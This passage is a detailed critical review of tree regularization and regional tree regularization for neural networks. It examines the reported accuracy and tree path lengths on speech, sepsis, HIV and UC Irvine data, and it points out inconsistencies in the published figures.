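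For a network with 10 million weights, even the 25-unit design would need 250 million input weights, and a window of 100 lists would hold a billion numbers. That might fit in memory, but 100 examples would cover an even smaller fraction of the possible directions. Since the APL depends on the weights only through the network's answers, an estimator could take the network's probabilities on a few thousand reference inputs instead of its weights. Its size would then not depend on the size of the target network, though it would still need labelled examples.

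### Do repeated runs give the same tree?

Wu and colleagues tested this on the artificial task with 14 features by training the network ten times from different random weights. Seven of the runs produced the same three-test tree. The main text of *Beyond Sparsity* gives λ for these runs as 7,000, but the appendix gives 1,000. The journal paper has the same discrepancy. With weak regularization (λ = 0.01), the trees varied widely in size and shape.

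The paper describes the other three trees as similar to the common one, with extra branches but "sharing the same splits and features". That is true of two of them, which add tests on the ninth and tenth features. The third tests features 14, 2, 4 and 13 but not the first, although the true label can be "yes" only when the first feature is on. It predicts "yes" for 99 of the 5,000 inputs, compared with 587 for the common tree. Features 8 to 14 are noise, so three of the ten runs ended with a tree that relied partly on noise.

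Ten runs are also too few for a precise estimate. If seven agree, the long-run share could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Agreement is also more likely on this task because its labels come from a simple rule. *Beyond Sparsity* reports similar stability on the sepsis data but gives no count.

The regional paper is much less positive, calling the original method unreliable across repeated runs. The 2021 journal paper makes nearly the same complaint, but only about the regional version, and says elsewhere that the optima don't vary much between runs. The 2020 repairs may explain part of the change, but the journal paper supports its claim with the 2018 runs, which predate the repairs. Counting matching trees on the hospital data, with and without the repairs, would be more informative.

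Wang, Lu and colleagues (2024) also used the estimator in *An Interpretable Power System Transient Stability Assessment Method with Expert Guiding Neural-Regression-Tree*, where they trained a network to predict whether a power grid will remain stable after a disturbance. Their estimator maps the network's weights to the average depth of a tree, as in the original method, but they retrain it in every epoch. They also developed a separate training strategy to keep it from overfitting, so the original team's code wasn't the only code with this difficulty. Their tree copies the network's probability instead of its yes-or-no answer, and its tests can use combinations of features taken from power engineering. Their work shows that another group could apply the approach successfully to a new problem, but it doesn't check the stability of the original medical results.

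### Trees that gradient descent can train

Since 2018, researchers have made progress on training decision trees by gradient descent, which raises the question of whether tree regularization still needs an estimator. The older approach is to soften the tree. *Soft Gradient Boosting with Learnable Feature Transforms for Sequential Regression* (2025) explains that an ordinary tree sends each input entirely left or entirely right, so no gradient can pass back through it to an earlier stage of the model. A soft tree replaces each test with a smooth curve, so an input might go 80% left and 20% right. This lets gradients through, but a person can no longer follow a single path. Turning the soft tree back into an ordinary one reduces accuracy, according to *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* (2026).

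*GradTree* (Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2023) keeps the tests hard and axis-aligned. It uses a straight-through operator, which makes hard decisions when computing the tree's prediction but treats them as smooth when computing the gradient. This lets gradient descent adjust all the tests together, whereas CART chooses them one at a time. On benchmarks with yes-or-no outcomes, GradTree outperformed existing methods. The thesis *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) presents GradTree and GRANDE, which extends the method to groups of trees and gives up some interpretability for better performance.

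With the straight-through operator, a model makes predictions with one function but trains on the gradient of another. *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* argues that this mismatch hampers training, and avoids it by writing the tree as a network of simple units that ordinary gradient descent can train with exact gradients. But its trees are oblique, so each test compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold, which is harder to read than a test like "age over 65". *Adaptive Multi-Branching for Shallow Decision Tree Induction* (2026) uses gradient descent to learn tests with more than two branches, then converts the result into a pruned tree in which each input follows one path.

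None of these methods directly replaces the path-length estimator, because they only adjust a tree's tests to fit a given set of labels. Tree regularization depends on how the fitted tree's path lengths would change if the labels changed, and those lengths don't change in a tree whose shape is fixed in advance. A trainable tree would be more useful for a different kind of penalty, in which a small tree is trained together with the network and the network is penalized wherever the two disagree. The tree's design would limit its size, so training would not require an estimate of the APL.

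## How much accuracy does a small tree cost?

On real data, a mild penalty often shortened the distilled tree without reducing AUC much, but making the tree short enough to follow usually reduced it more. Wu and colleagues started with a simpler task with only two features, so they could plot the network's boundary between "yes" and "no".

### A border they could plot

The inputs are points in a square with sides of length 1. A point's true label is "yes" if it lies above the parabola

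y = 5(x − 0.5)² + 0.4

The curve is a U that extends past the top of the square, so the "yes" region covers about 28% of the area. Wu and colleagues drew 500 random points (200 according to their appendix) and flipped the labels of 10% of the points in a band around the curve, about 14 in all. They held out 30% of the points for testing. The network had hidden layers of 100, 100 and 10 units, far more than the task needs, so it could easily fit the wrong labels.

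They trained this network with an L1, an L2 or a tree penalty, each at many values of λ. The L2 borders were rounded, the L1 borders had sharper corners, and the tree penalty produced borders made of horizontal and vertical pieces. At large λ, the L1 and L2 penalties flattened the border into a straight line.

A straight line fits a U badly. The best horizontal line classifies about 78% of the square correctly, compared with 72% for always answering "no". Three axis-aligned tests can form a box with its bottom at y = 0.49 and its sides at x = 0.24 and x = 0.76, which classifies about 93% of the square correctly. The box's tree has an APL of only 1.9 if it tests the height first. This explains the main result, that the tree-regularized networks had higher AUCs than the L1 and L2 networks at APLs between 0 and 5.

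The shape of the border favors the tree penalty here. If the true border were a diagonal line, heavy L1 or L2 penalties would do little harm, while a tree would need many splits to approximate it. The test set also has only 150 points, which gives an AUC near 0.9 a standard error of about 0.03, so the plot can reveal only large differences.

### The sepsis, HIV and speech data

The sepsis data come from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. At each hour, the network predicts death in hospital, death within 90 days, the need for mechanical ventilation, and two measures of the dose of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The HIV data come from the EuResist database, where each time step covers four to six months of treatment. The outcomes include death, whether the therapy suppressed the virus, whether the patient had trouble keeping to the medication, and whether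 the CD4 immune cell count fell to a dangerous level.

The speech dataset, TIMIT, contains recordings of 630 Americans reading ten sentences each. At each time step, the network predicts whether the sound is a stop consonant, such as "b" or "g", which is made by briefly blocking the flow of air.

| | Sepsis | HIV | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 11,786 patients | 53,236 patients | 6,303 recordings |
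| Average number of time steps | 15 | 14 | 614 |
| Features | 35 | 40 | 26 |
| Outcomes | 5 | 15 | 1 |

Two of the published figures look wrong. Wu and colleagues divide the sepsis patients into 7,070 for training, 1,769 for validation and 294 for testing, which leaves 2,653 unaccounted for. A test set of 2,947 would include them all, so the last digit was probably left off. The HIV and speech splits add up, but the HIV models seem to have had 76 features, not the published 40. The appendix gives 1,155 weights for a logistic regression with 15 outcomes, which is 77 per outcome, one for each of 76 features plus a constant.

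For all three datasets, Wu and colleagues built the recurrent target network from gated recurrent units (GRUs), which learn how much of the information from earlier time steps to replace. Each unit computes a candidate value from the current input and the previous state, and then mixes it with its old value:

new value = (1 − z) × old value + z × candidate

The update gate z is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the same inputs. When z = 0.1, the unit keeps 90% of its old value, so a measurement can influence predictions many hours later.

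### What happens as λ rises

The appendix to *Beyond Sparsity* lists AUCs on held-out data. These are the results for the speech network, which has 75 units:

| λ | AUC | APL |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.962 | 69.0 |
| 10 | 0.929 | 46.7 |
| 100 | 0.891 | 40.1 |
| 500 | 0.900 | 28.4 |
| 700 | 0.863 | 25.1 |
| 800 | 0.747 | 22.7 |
| 6,000 | 0.544 | 11.1 |

At λ = 500, the APL is 59% lower than without the penalty. The AUC is 0.062 lower, which means the network ranks 10% of pairs (one stop and one other sound) in the wrong order, up from 3.8%. Above λ = 500, the AUC falls steeply. Raising λ from 700 to 800 lowers the APL by only 2.5 tests but lowers the AUC by 0.116. At an APL of 11.1, the network's ranking is close to random.

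The sepsis network has 100 units and predicts all five outcomes at once. Its path lengths are sums over five trees, so the last column divides them by five:

| λ | AUC, ventilation | AUC, death in hospital | Summed APL | Average per tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.878 | 0.733 | 94.2 | 18.8 |
| 70 | 0.881 | 0.736 | 61.0 | 12.2 |
| 2,000 | 0.834 | 0.723 | 48.2 | 9.6 |
| 5,000 | 0.675 | 0.655 | 26.1 | 5.2 |
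| 8,000 | 0.503 | 0.530 | 13.4 | 2.7 |

Here, with a mild penalty of λ = 70, the trees are a third shorter and the AUC is slightly higher for all five outcomes. At λ = 2,000, the AUC falls by about 0.01 for the two death outcomes, 0.036 for the two vasopressor outcomes and 0.045 for ventilation. At λ = 5,000, it falls by 0.07 to 0.20.

The HIV results vary even more between outcomes. A penalty with λ = 2,000 lowers the summed APL from 67.2 to 49.8. The AUC for death falls only from 0.822 to 0.817, while the AUC for a low CD4 count falls from 0.698 to 0.634. At λ = 8,000, the network still predicts death with an AUC of 0.741, but its predictions of low CD4 counts and therapy success are about as good as chance. The penalty adds up the APLs of all the outcomes, so it does not protect the accuracy of an outcome that needs a longer tree.

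Small differences in these tables don't mean much. The appendix gives no spread over repeated runs, and the results don't change smoothly with λ. On speech, the AUC rises when λ goes from 100 to 500. On the HIV data, a penalty of λ = 0.01 should have almost no effect, yet the summed APL is 91.0 with it and 67.2 without.

### The printed trees are much shorter

The trees that Wu and colleagues print for the sepsis network don't match these path lengths. The journal paper includes four of the five trees at λ = 2,000, with the number of inputs at every leaf, so we can work out each APL:

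| Outcome | APL of the printed tree |
|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 3.1 |
| Death within 90 days | 2.3 |
| Mechanical ventilation | 1.8 |
| Maximum vasopressor dose | 1.2 |

These add up to 8.4. The missing tree, for the median vasopressor dose, would need an APL of about 40 to bring the total to the 48.2 in the appendix. That is very unlikely, because the network predicts the median and maximum doses almost equally well and the tree for the maximum is tiny. The HIV results have the same problem. The printed tree for trouble keeping to the medication has an APL of 3.1, but the plot for that outcome covers path lengths from about 15 to 27.

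A different minimum leaf size could explain this. The printed sepsis trees have at least 1,000 hours in every leaf, so a tree for 100,852 hours can have at most 100 leaves, and its APL would be below 7 if it were balanced. With that minimum, the unpenalized network's average of 18.8 would require extremely lopsided trees, but it would be unsurprising if leaves could hold only a few hours each. Wu and colleagues may have measured APL on separate trees with a smaller minimum leaf size, as they did in the image experiments.

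If so, the appendix measures long trees that copy the network closely, while a doctor would see short trees that copy it more roughly. The AUC of 0.834 for ventilation would then be paired with a printed tree of 1.8 tests, but the network is more complicated than that tree suggests.

### Comparing penalties at equal path length

Wu and colleagues also trained the networks with L1 and L2 penalties, fitted trees to the results, and compared AUCs at similar path lengths. They report these advantages for the tree penalty:

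| Task | Range of APL | Gain in AUC over L1 and L2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 2–10 | 0.05–0.1 |
| Speech | 20–30 | 0.05–0.1 |
| HIV, low CD4 count | 10–15 | 0.03–0.15 |
| HIV, keeping to medication | 19–25 | 0.03–0.05 |

All the methods did badly on the last task when paths were shorter. Wu and colleagues also tried elastic nets, which combine L1 and L2, and saw no visible difference from using either alone, though they don't show those results.

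These gains are larger than the irregularities in the tables, and they appear on three unrelated datasets. They are good evidence that penalizing a distilled tree's length directly is a better way to get a short tree than relying on small weights.

But the comparison uses APL to evaluate every network, and only the tree penalty was designed to reduce it. Wu and colleagues write in the journal paper that they "coincidentally use APL" to evaluate simulatability. The L1 networks would presumably do better if the measure were the number of weights equal to zero. APL is a reasonable measure if the goal is a short tree, but it doesn't test whether people understand the tree-regularized networks better.

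### What about a smaller network?

L1 and L2 aren't the only alternatives. A network with five units can't draw as complicated a border as one with 100, so its tree may be shorter without any penalty. The appendix to *Beyond Sparsity* includes such networks, as well as logistic regression, but the main text doesn't discuss them. On speech:

| Model | AUC | APL |
|---|---|---|
| 75 units, λ = 5 | 0.930 | 55.8 |
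| 5 units, no penalty | 0.945 | 49.3 |
| 75 units, λ = 10 | 0.929 | 46.7 |
| 1 unit, no penalty | 0.917 | 42.6 |
| 75 units, λ = 100 | 0.891 | 40.1 |
| 75 units, λ = 500 | 0.900 | 28.4 |
| Logistic regression | 0.775 | 23.5 |
| 75 units, λ = 800 | 0.747 | 22.7 |

For average path lengths (APL) above 40, shrinking the network works at least as well as the penalty. The five-unit network has a higher AUC and a lower APL than the large network at λ = 5, with 490 weights instead of 23,100. The penalty is useful for shorter trees, because no unpenalized GRU network in the table has an APL under 42, while the penalized network still has an AUC of 0.900 at an APL of 28.4. By λ = 800 the penalized network has lost this advantage, and logistic regression does slightly better at about the same APL.

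The sepsis results are worse for the penalty. The path lengths here are again sums over all five outcomes:

| Model | AUC, ventilation | Summed APL |
|---|---|---|
| 25 units, no penalty | 0.890 | 62.0 |
| 100 units, λ = 70 | 0.881 | 61.0 |
| 100 units, λ = 2,000 | 0.834 | 48.2 |
| 5 units, no penalty | 0.880 | 45.4 |
| Logistic regression | 0.824 | 32.5 |
| 100 units, λ = 5,000 | 0.675 | 26.1 |

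The five-unit network beats the penalized network at λ = 2,000 on all five outcomes, and its trees are shorter. The trees for logistic regression are only slightly longer than those for the network at λ = 5,000, and its AUCs are much higher, by 0.15 for ventilation. With only 35 measurements, a person can also work through logistic regression without a tree. There are no penalized results with tree lengths between 26.1 and 48.2, so a value of λ between 2,000 and 5,000 might have done better.

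On the HIV data, the penalized 100-unit network (λ = 300) predicts death better than the unpenalized five-unit network, with an AUC of 0.818 compared with 0.681, and has a lower summed APL, 54.1 compared with 58.3. It also predicts CD4 counts and adherence to medication better, but therapy success slightly worse. Five units may be too few for this task.

The obvious next experiment is to penalize a small network. A five-unit network would also make path length much easier to estimate, because the estimator takes all the network's weights as input. But the appendix lists penalized results only for large networks, so we can't tell whether combining the penalty with a small network would help.

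### "Without sacrificing predictive power"

*Beyond Sparsity* says in its abstract that tree regularization makes models easier to simulate than L1 or L2 penalties do "without sacrificing predictive power". The plots support this when the comparison is with L1 and L2 at equal path length, but when it is with the unpenalized network, the tables support it only for mild penalties, such as λ = 70 on the sepsis data. The abstract of the journal paper makes the broader claim that networks can be made to resemble compact trees without a significant loss of accuracy.

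How much accuracy one gives up for a readable tree depends on what counts as readable, and Wu and colleagues have changed their minds about that. In 2018 they described trees with path lengths of up to 25 as small enough to simulate by hand. In the journal paper, they set the limit at about 10 and say that a tree with an APL beyond 20 would be extremely hard, if not impossible, for a person to understand.

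Speech fails the stricter standard. The only listed network with an APL below 10 has an AUC of 0.509. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they could reduce the APL only from about 60 to 30 before losing too much performance, and that 30 is still not interpretable. A shorter tree might not have helped much, because the speech features are coefficients that summarize the frequencies in a sound, and a test on one of them would mean little to most people. Wu and colleagues write in the journal paper that data like these need different features before the method can be useful.

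The sepsis network meets the standard at λ = 2,000, where the average per tree is 9.6. Its AUC is between 0.01 and 0.045 lower than that of the same network without the penalty. That 100-unit network is a weak baseline because it overfits. Unpenalized networks with 25 or 30 units have the highest AUCs among the GRU networks. Compared with the best of these for each outcome, the loss is between 0.03 and 0.06. A hospital might accept that loss in exchange for a model its doctors can check.

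### Correcting a simpler model

Wu and colleagues also tried giving the neural network less to do by using the hybrid model mentioned earlier, the GRU-HMM. The hidden Markov model predicts the outcome from its estimate of the current hidden state, and the GRU corrects the remaining errors. They train both parts together but penalize only the GRU, reasoning that people can inspect the hidden states directly.

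On speech, with 50 hidden states and 25 GRU units, Wu and colleagues obtained these results:

| λ | AUC of the hybrid | APL of the GRU part |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.969 | 67.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.939 | 38.0 |
| 4,000 | 0.931 | 21.7 |
| 7,000 | 0.929 | 10.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.9125 | 0 |

At an APL of 10.1, the hybrid has an AUC of 0.929, while the plain GRU network is close to guessing. Most of this improvement comes from the hidden Markov model, which has an AUC of 0.919 on its own with 50 states, so the correction adds about 0.01. At an APL of 0, the hybrid does slightly worse than the hidden Markov model alone.

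The APL also leaves out the hidden Markov model, which does most of the predicting. When Wu and colleagues fitted a tree to the predictions of the 50-state model, its APL was 63.8. Following the model directly is also hard, because updating the probabilities of 50 states takes 2,500 multiplications at every time step, before taking the new sound into account. A person might be able to tell what kind of sound each state represents, but that is a looser kind of interpretability than working through a prediction. The tree for the GRU part describes only the correction. If it copies yes-or-no answers, as in the plain networks, it can show whether the correction raises or lowers the predicted probability but not by how much.

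For ventilation in the sepsis data, Wu and colleagues say the hybrid needs an APL of 28 to reach an AUC of 0.88, while a GRU network with the same number of states needs 60. Both figures match the appendix's sums over all five outcomes, so the average per tree is about 6 for the hybrid and 12 for the GRU. The hybrid's figure again excludes the hidden Markov model.

The HIV results for the hybrid appear to contain a copying error. In the appendix, the AUCs for a low CD4 count at λ = 0.5, 50, 200, 600 and 1,000 match, to every digit given, the AUCs for ventilation in the sepsis table at the same values of λ. Two other numbers in the table also match. The CD4 values would be surprising even without these matches, because they jump from 0.792 with no penalty to 0.879 at λ = 0.5. That column is not reliable enough to use until Wu and colleagues correct or confirm it.

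### Later results on intensive-care data

In the journal paper, Wu and colleagues returned to the sepsis data, using a feedforward network, which has no memory of earlier hours, to predict treatment with vasopressors, sedation, ventilation and kidney support. They trained the network with the single-tree penalty three times at each of 20 values of λ. They had much more trouble than before finding networks that were both simple and accurate.

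For vasopressors, most penalized networks stayed close to the unpenalized ones, with trees that were hardly any shorter. With patients divided by type of care unit, some networks for sedation and ventilation had both low AUCs and long trees. If the penalty were simply too strong, the trees should be short, so training probably failed to find a good solution in those runs.

These results aren't directly comparable with those of 2018 because the network and most of the outcomes are different. Wu and colleagues also measured APL separately for each group of patients and averaged it, whereas the penalty applied to one tree for all patients. They conclude that a single small tree is too strict a requirement for a varied patient population.

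## What changes when each region of the input gets its own tree?

Regional tree regularization still trains a single network, but it divides the inputs into regions and fits a separate decision tree to the network's predictions in each one. Wu and colleagues divided the sepsis data into three regions by SOFA score, a standard measure of organ failure. The trees for mechanical ventilation differed considerably between two of those regions.

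In the high-score region, the tree has one test. It predicts "yes" if the patient is below about 13 on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which runs from 3 for a deep coma to 15 for fully awake. In the low-score region, the tree has three tests, which don't use the coma score. They use the share of oxygen in the air the patient breathes and the oxygen saturation of the blood. Based on the printed counts, the APL is 1.0 over 11,903 inputs in the first region and 1.7 over 8,676 in the second.

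A single tree for both groups would first have to test which group a patient belongs to. Adding that test above the two trees raises the APL over both groups from 1.3 to 2.3. The regional penalty does not count this test, because clinicians already think of these patients as different groups.

The global penalty can also treat groups unequally. Because APL is an average, complicated rules for a small group add little to it, so the penalty does little to simplify them. Wu and colleagues worry more about the opposite case, in which training lowers the average by giving everyone in a simple group the same answer. A doctor who sorts patients by severity would then learn nothing from the model about the patients in that group.

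### The regions

Regions can't overlap, and someone has to choose them before training starts. Wu and colleagues used these:

| Data | Basis for the regions | Regions |
|---|---|---|
| Four UC Irvine datasets | Clusters of similar examples | 5 |
| Sepsis | SOFA score: more than one standard deviation below the mean, within one, or more than one above | 3 |
| Sepsis | Care unit: medical, surgical, trauma surgical, cardiac or cardiac surgical | 5 |
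| HIV | CD4 cells per cubic millimetre at the start: below 200, 200–300, 300–500 or above 500 | 4 |

Intensive-care physicians suggested both ways of dividing the sepsis patients, and medical experts advised on the HIV groups.

A regional tree describes the network for every input in its region, while a local explanation describes it only very near one input. The local method of Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), for example, approximates the network near one patient with a weighted sum of a few features. A doctor can't tell how far that approximation extends, and it may not apply to the next patient, even a similar one.

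Wu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a two-feature example whose true border changes at x = 0.4. The network learned the right border when it had two regions that met at 0.4, but an oversimplified one under the global penalty. To imitate local explanations, they also made the regions as small as possible, and the rules then varied wildly between neighboring points. The imitation is imperfect because local methods usually explain a finished network and don't affect its training.

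### Adding up the path lengths

If APL₁ is the average path length in the first region, APL₂ in the second, and so on up to R regions, the simplest penalty is

λ × (APL₁ + APL₂ + … + APL_R)

Wu and colleagues describe this as equivalent to penalizing a global tree that branches by region first. The two are exactly equivalent only when every region has the same number of inputs, because a global tree's APL weights each region by its number of inputs, while the sum counts every region equally.

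The problem with the sum is that training can reduce it as much by simplifying an easy region as by simplifying a hard one. Suppose regions A and B have 100 patients each. In A, one test separates 50 "yes" patients from 50 "no" patients, and the network predicts nearly all of them correctly and confidently. In B, the tree has an APL of 6. If the network instead gave every patient in A a probability just below 0.5, the prediction loss would rise by about 69 (100 × ln 2), and the sum of the APLs would fall from 7 to 6. Once λ is above 69, the network has a lower total loss if it stops distinguishing between the patients in A, even though region B stays as complicated as before.

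Something like this happened on an artificial task with a simple border in one region and a more complex border in the other. Wu and colleagues trained the network with the sum penalty from two sets of starting weights, and both times the network ended up giving a single answer throughout one of the regions.

### Penalizing only the most complex region

They therefore replaced the sum with the maximum:

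λ × max(APL₁, APL₂, …, APL_R)

In the example above, giving everyone in A the same answer would no longer lower the penalty, because B's tree would still keep it at 6. Raising λ doesn't change this as long as B has the longer tree.

The papers call the maximum an L0 norm, but L0 usually means the number of nonzero entries, and the maximum is the L∞ norm. For three regions with APLs of 6.0, 5.6 and 3.0, L0 would be 3 and L∞ would be 6.0.

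Training with the maximum is also slow. At each step, only the region with the highest APL affects the penalty's gradient, but all the regions share the network's weights. A step that simplifies one region can complicate another, which then has the highest APL, and the next steps simplify that region while complicating the first. Wu and colleagues found that training tended to get trapped in such "oscillatory minima".

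### Sparsemax

Their solution is sparsemax, which turns a list of numbers into non-negative weights that add up to 1, and can give the lower numbers a weight of exactly zero. It finds the list of such weights that is closest to the original list in straight-line distance. To do this, it subtracts the same threshold from every number and replaces any negative result with zero.

With APLs of 6.0, 5.6 and 3.0, the threshold has to make the remaining amounts add up to 1. If only the first region counted, the threshold would be 5.0, but 5.6 is also above 5.0, so the second region has to count too. With both, the threshold is

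(6.0 + 5.6 − 1) / 2 = 5.3

The third region is well below this. The weights are therefore 6.0 − 5.3 = 0.7, 5.6 − 5.3 = 0.3, and 0. Softmax, a more common way to turn numbers into weights, never gives a weight of exactly zero:

| APL of the region | Maximum | Softmax | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.7 |
| 5.6 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.3 |
| 3.0 | 0 | 0.03 | 0 |

Sparsemax penalizes the two most complex regions together, which should reduce the oscillation, and doesn't penalize the simple one. Wu and colleagues report that training was faster and more stable with sparsemax than with the maximum. They also found that softmax still reduced simple regions to trivial answers, as the sum did.

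The preprint of the journal paper prints the sorting step of the sparsemax algorithm backwards. If we follow it literally, the three weights come out as 1.47, 1.07 and 0, which add up to 2.53. Wu and colleagues left the algorithm out of the published version.

Neither the regional paper nor the journal paper writes out how the weights enter the training objective. A caption in the journal paper says that regions ignored by sparsemax don't contribute to it, so the most natural reading is a weighted average of the APLs:

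λ × (0.7 × 6.0 + 0.3 × 5.6 + 0 × 3.0) = 5.88λ

Even on this reading, there are two ways to compute the gradient. If the program holds the weights fixed during each step, the penalty's slope is 0.7 with respect to the first region's APL and 0.3 with respect to the second's. If it also accounts for how the weights change, the slopes are 0.9 and 0.1. The papers mention that the derivatives of sparsemax are well known, which suggests the second option.

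With that option, the penalty can rise slightly when one region becomes simpler and none becomes more complex. For example, if the second region's APL fell from 5.6 to 5.3, the weights would become 0.85 and 0.15, and the weighted average would rise from 5.88 to 5.895. An effect this small probably matters little in practice, but holding the weights fixed would avoid it.

Sparsemax is sensitive to the scale of the APLs because it gives zero weight to any region whose APL is at least one test below the highest. When a network predicts several outcomes, Wu and colleagues add up the outcomes' APLs within each region, which makes gaps of more than one test likely. If the highest sum is at least one test above all the others, sparsemax gives that region all the weight, just as the maximum does. Dividing each sum by the number of outcomes would let more regions receive weight.

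### Four public datasets

The first experiments on real data used four UC Irvine datasets, on bank marketing, gamma rays, incomes and wine. Wu and colleagues split each into five regions with k-means, an algorithm that groups similar examples around a chosen number of centers. The target network had five hidden layers of 64 to 128 units. They trained it for 500 epochs at 20 values of λ between 0.0001 and 10, with three random seeds, and did not stop early, so that any overfitting would remain visible.

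They compared the sparsemax penalty with the global tree penalty, the node-count penalty, L2, the sum of the regional APLs and no penalty. They also grew ordinary decision trees from the true labels, one for the whole dataset and one for each region. To compare the networks on the same scale, they fitted a tree to every network in each region and averaged the five regional APLs on test data.

| Dataset | Rows | Average APL at which the regional version led the global one |
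|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 45,211 | 3–6 |
| Gamma rays | 19,020 | 4–7 |
| Incomes | 48,842 | 5–8 |
| Wine | 4,898 | 3–4 |

The regional version reached the highest F1 score on all four datasets, and it produced many more networks with short trees than the global penalty did. The unpenalized networks did poorly because they overfitted. With a very strong penalty, the regional networks performed about as well as the ordinary trees grown for each region.

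The comparison with the global penalty somewhat favors the regional methods, because only they trained networks to have short trees within these five regions. Comparing sparsemax with the sum is more informative, because the sum penalty reduces exactly the quantity on the horizontal axis, apart from a constant factor. Wu and colleagues still found that sparsemax was better at finding networks with short trees and good predictions, which supports their argument that the sum needlessly simplifies regions that are already simple.

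On the bank data, the highest plotted F1 score is about 0.20. A model that answers "yes" for everyone has an F1 of 2q / (1 + q), where q is the share of true "yes" cases. About 12% of the customers in this dataset said yes to the bank's offer, so this model would have an F1 of 0.21.

The F1 scores for wine have a similar problem. They reach about 0.80, which a model could match by always answering "yes" if two-thirds of the wines were labeled "yes". Wu and colleagues say they labeled wines with a quality score of 5 or more "yes", and far more than two-thirds of the wines qualify. The networks may still rank customers and wines well, but we would need the AUC to know. The gamma-ray and income results, with F1 scores up to about 0.75 and 0.6, are better evidence.

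### Sepsis

For the sepsis data, Wu and colleagues used the feedforward network described earlier, which predicts treatments. Because there are five outcomes, each penalty calculation requires 15 trees for the SOFA regions or 25 for the care units.

They plot four treatments for both sets of regions and report that every plot has a range of APLs where sparsemax has a much higher AUC than the other methods. They don't give numbers for the ranges or the differences. The global penalty often failed to find networks that were both simple and accurate here, so some of the gap may reflect how badly the global version trained. But the result agrees with the UC Irvine experiments and holds for two quite different ways of grouping the patients.

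Summing the penalty over outcomes brings back a version of the problem that led Wu and colleagues to reject a sum over regions. Sparsemax discourages training from sacrificing accuracy in a simple region, but it doesn't protect a simple outcome within the most complex region. If ventilation needs one test there and sedation needs six, predicting the same ventilation outcome for every patient in that region lowers the penalty as much as removing one test on average from the sedation tree. Taking the maximum over outcomes as well as regions would fix this.

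The baselines also omit an obvious alternative, a separate tree-regularized network for each region. A shared network can learn from all the patients, which should help most in small regions. Separate networks would each have less data, but simplifying one couldn't complicate another, so training wouldn't oscillate between regions. Without this comparison, we can't tell whether sharing data matters more than avoiding oscillation.

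### HIV

On the HIV data, Wu and colleagues report more accurate predictions and simpler explanations for all four outcomes they plot. However, most of these networks would still have trees that are too long to follow. The plots cover these ranges:

| Outcome | Average path length | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 10–22 | 0.70–0.875 |
| Onset of AIDS | 4–6 | 0.55–0.59 |
| Keeping to medication | 14–24 | 0.55–0.80 |
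| Viral suppression | 12.5–30 | 0.55–0.75 |

Only the trees for predicting the onset of AIDS are clearly below the readable limit of about 10, and the predictions for that task are barely better than guessing. The regional penalty may well beat the alternatives on this data, but it doesn't make the network simulatable at the accuracies shown.

The printed trees for predicting death look much shorter. The journal paper shows three, for regions labelled high, middle and low mortality, and their counts give APLs between 3.1 and 3.4. As with the earlier sepsis trees, these are probably not the trees whose path lengths are plotted.

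The tree for the middle region has nine tests, on the amount of virus in the blood, mutations in the virus and drugs the patient has taken, but the same class has the majority in all ten leaves. The tests separate patients by their estimated risk of being in the smaller class, which ranges from about 5% to 33%, but none of them changes the yes-or-no answer. The pruning step that Wu and colleagues describe should have reduced this tree to a single leaf with an APL of 0, and it should have removed five of the eight tests in the high-mortality tree.

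These counts may not be reliable. The high and middle regions can't overlap, yet both have exactly 71,289 inputs, and both trees contain a leaf with 3,574 inputs of one class and 792 of the other. Copying errors are more likely than coincidence. If the middle tree is right, though, the network gives nearly all patients in that region the same answer, which is the kind of collapse the regional penalty was supposed to prevent.

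### The cost of several estimators

Each region needs its own path-length estimator, trained on that region's APLs. Relatively small changes in the network can greatly alter its answers in one region, so Wu and colleagues retrained the estimators often (every 50 steps on the UC Irvine data) and needed the estimator repairs described earlier.

They timed the method over 100 trials on the sepsis data with five regions:

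| Penalty | Base time per epoch | Creating examples and training estimators |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | 2.39 s | none |
| Global tree | 5.90 s | 21.42 s |
| Regional trees | 6.60 s | 39.88 s |

The labels here follow the journal paper. Retraining five estimators takes less than twice as long as retraining one, and each extra region adds about 4.6 seconds. If that rate held, 25 regions would take about 130 seconds. Wu and colleagues suggest that with many regions, the program could retrain only some of the estimators each time. It could choose which ones by treating the choice as a bandit problem, in which a program learns by trial and error which options are worth its limited time.

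### Choosing the regions

The method works best where experts already divide up the inputs. A nurse knows which care unit a patient is in, so choosing the right tree takes no effort. With k-means regions, a person who wanted to know which of the five bank trees applies to a customer would have to compare the customer's 17 features with each of the five centers. That takes 85 comparisons before the first test in the tree, and the APL doesn't include them. The clusters also need not match any grouping a person would recognize, and the borders between them are usually slanted, which makes them hard to reproduce with a tree. Wu and colleagues chose k-means as a generic way to show that the method applies widely. The UC Irvine results therefore provide evidence about training, but little about whether people would find the regions useful.

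Regions defined by experts can cause problems too. The SOFA score includes points for vasopressor treatment, which is one of the outcomes the sepsis network predicts, so choosing a vasopressor tree by SOFA score may already use part of the answer. Sharp cut-offs are also a weakness. HIV patients with CD4 counts of 199 and 201 get different trees, and if their predictions differ, the only reason may be the choice of 200 as the border. Local explanations can also differ between similar patients, but with regional trees the doctor at least knows where the rules change.

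The penalty ignores how many patients a region contains. Removing a test from the most complex region's tree lowers the penalty by the same amount whether the region has 50 patients or 5,000, but mispredicting 50 patients adds much less to the prediction loss. So with the maximum or sparsemax, a small region that needs complicated rules is the easiest to oversimplify. The minimum leaf size, h, can also hide complexity in small regions, because CART can't split a region with fewer than 2h inputs. Such a region has an APL of 0 however complicated the network's predictions are there.

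A doctor treating one patient needs only the trees for that patient's region, so the doctor has no more to read than with the global version, and the trees may be shorter. An auditor checking the whole model has to read the trees for every region, which means 25 trees for five outcomes and five care units. The auditor would also have to compare trees across regions to judge whether a difference has a medical reason or is due to chance, and the penalty does not make the trees similar.

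Training could, in principle, also choose the regions, but it would then need a penalty on them too. Otherwise it could simplify the trees by making the borders between regions more complex, which the APL doesn't measure. A short tree could define the regions and keep their borders readable, but that tree and the regional trees below it would together form one larger global tree.

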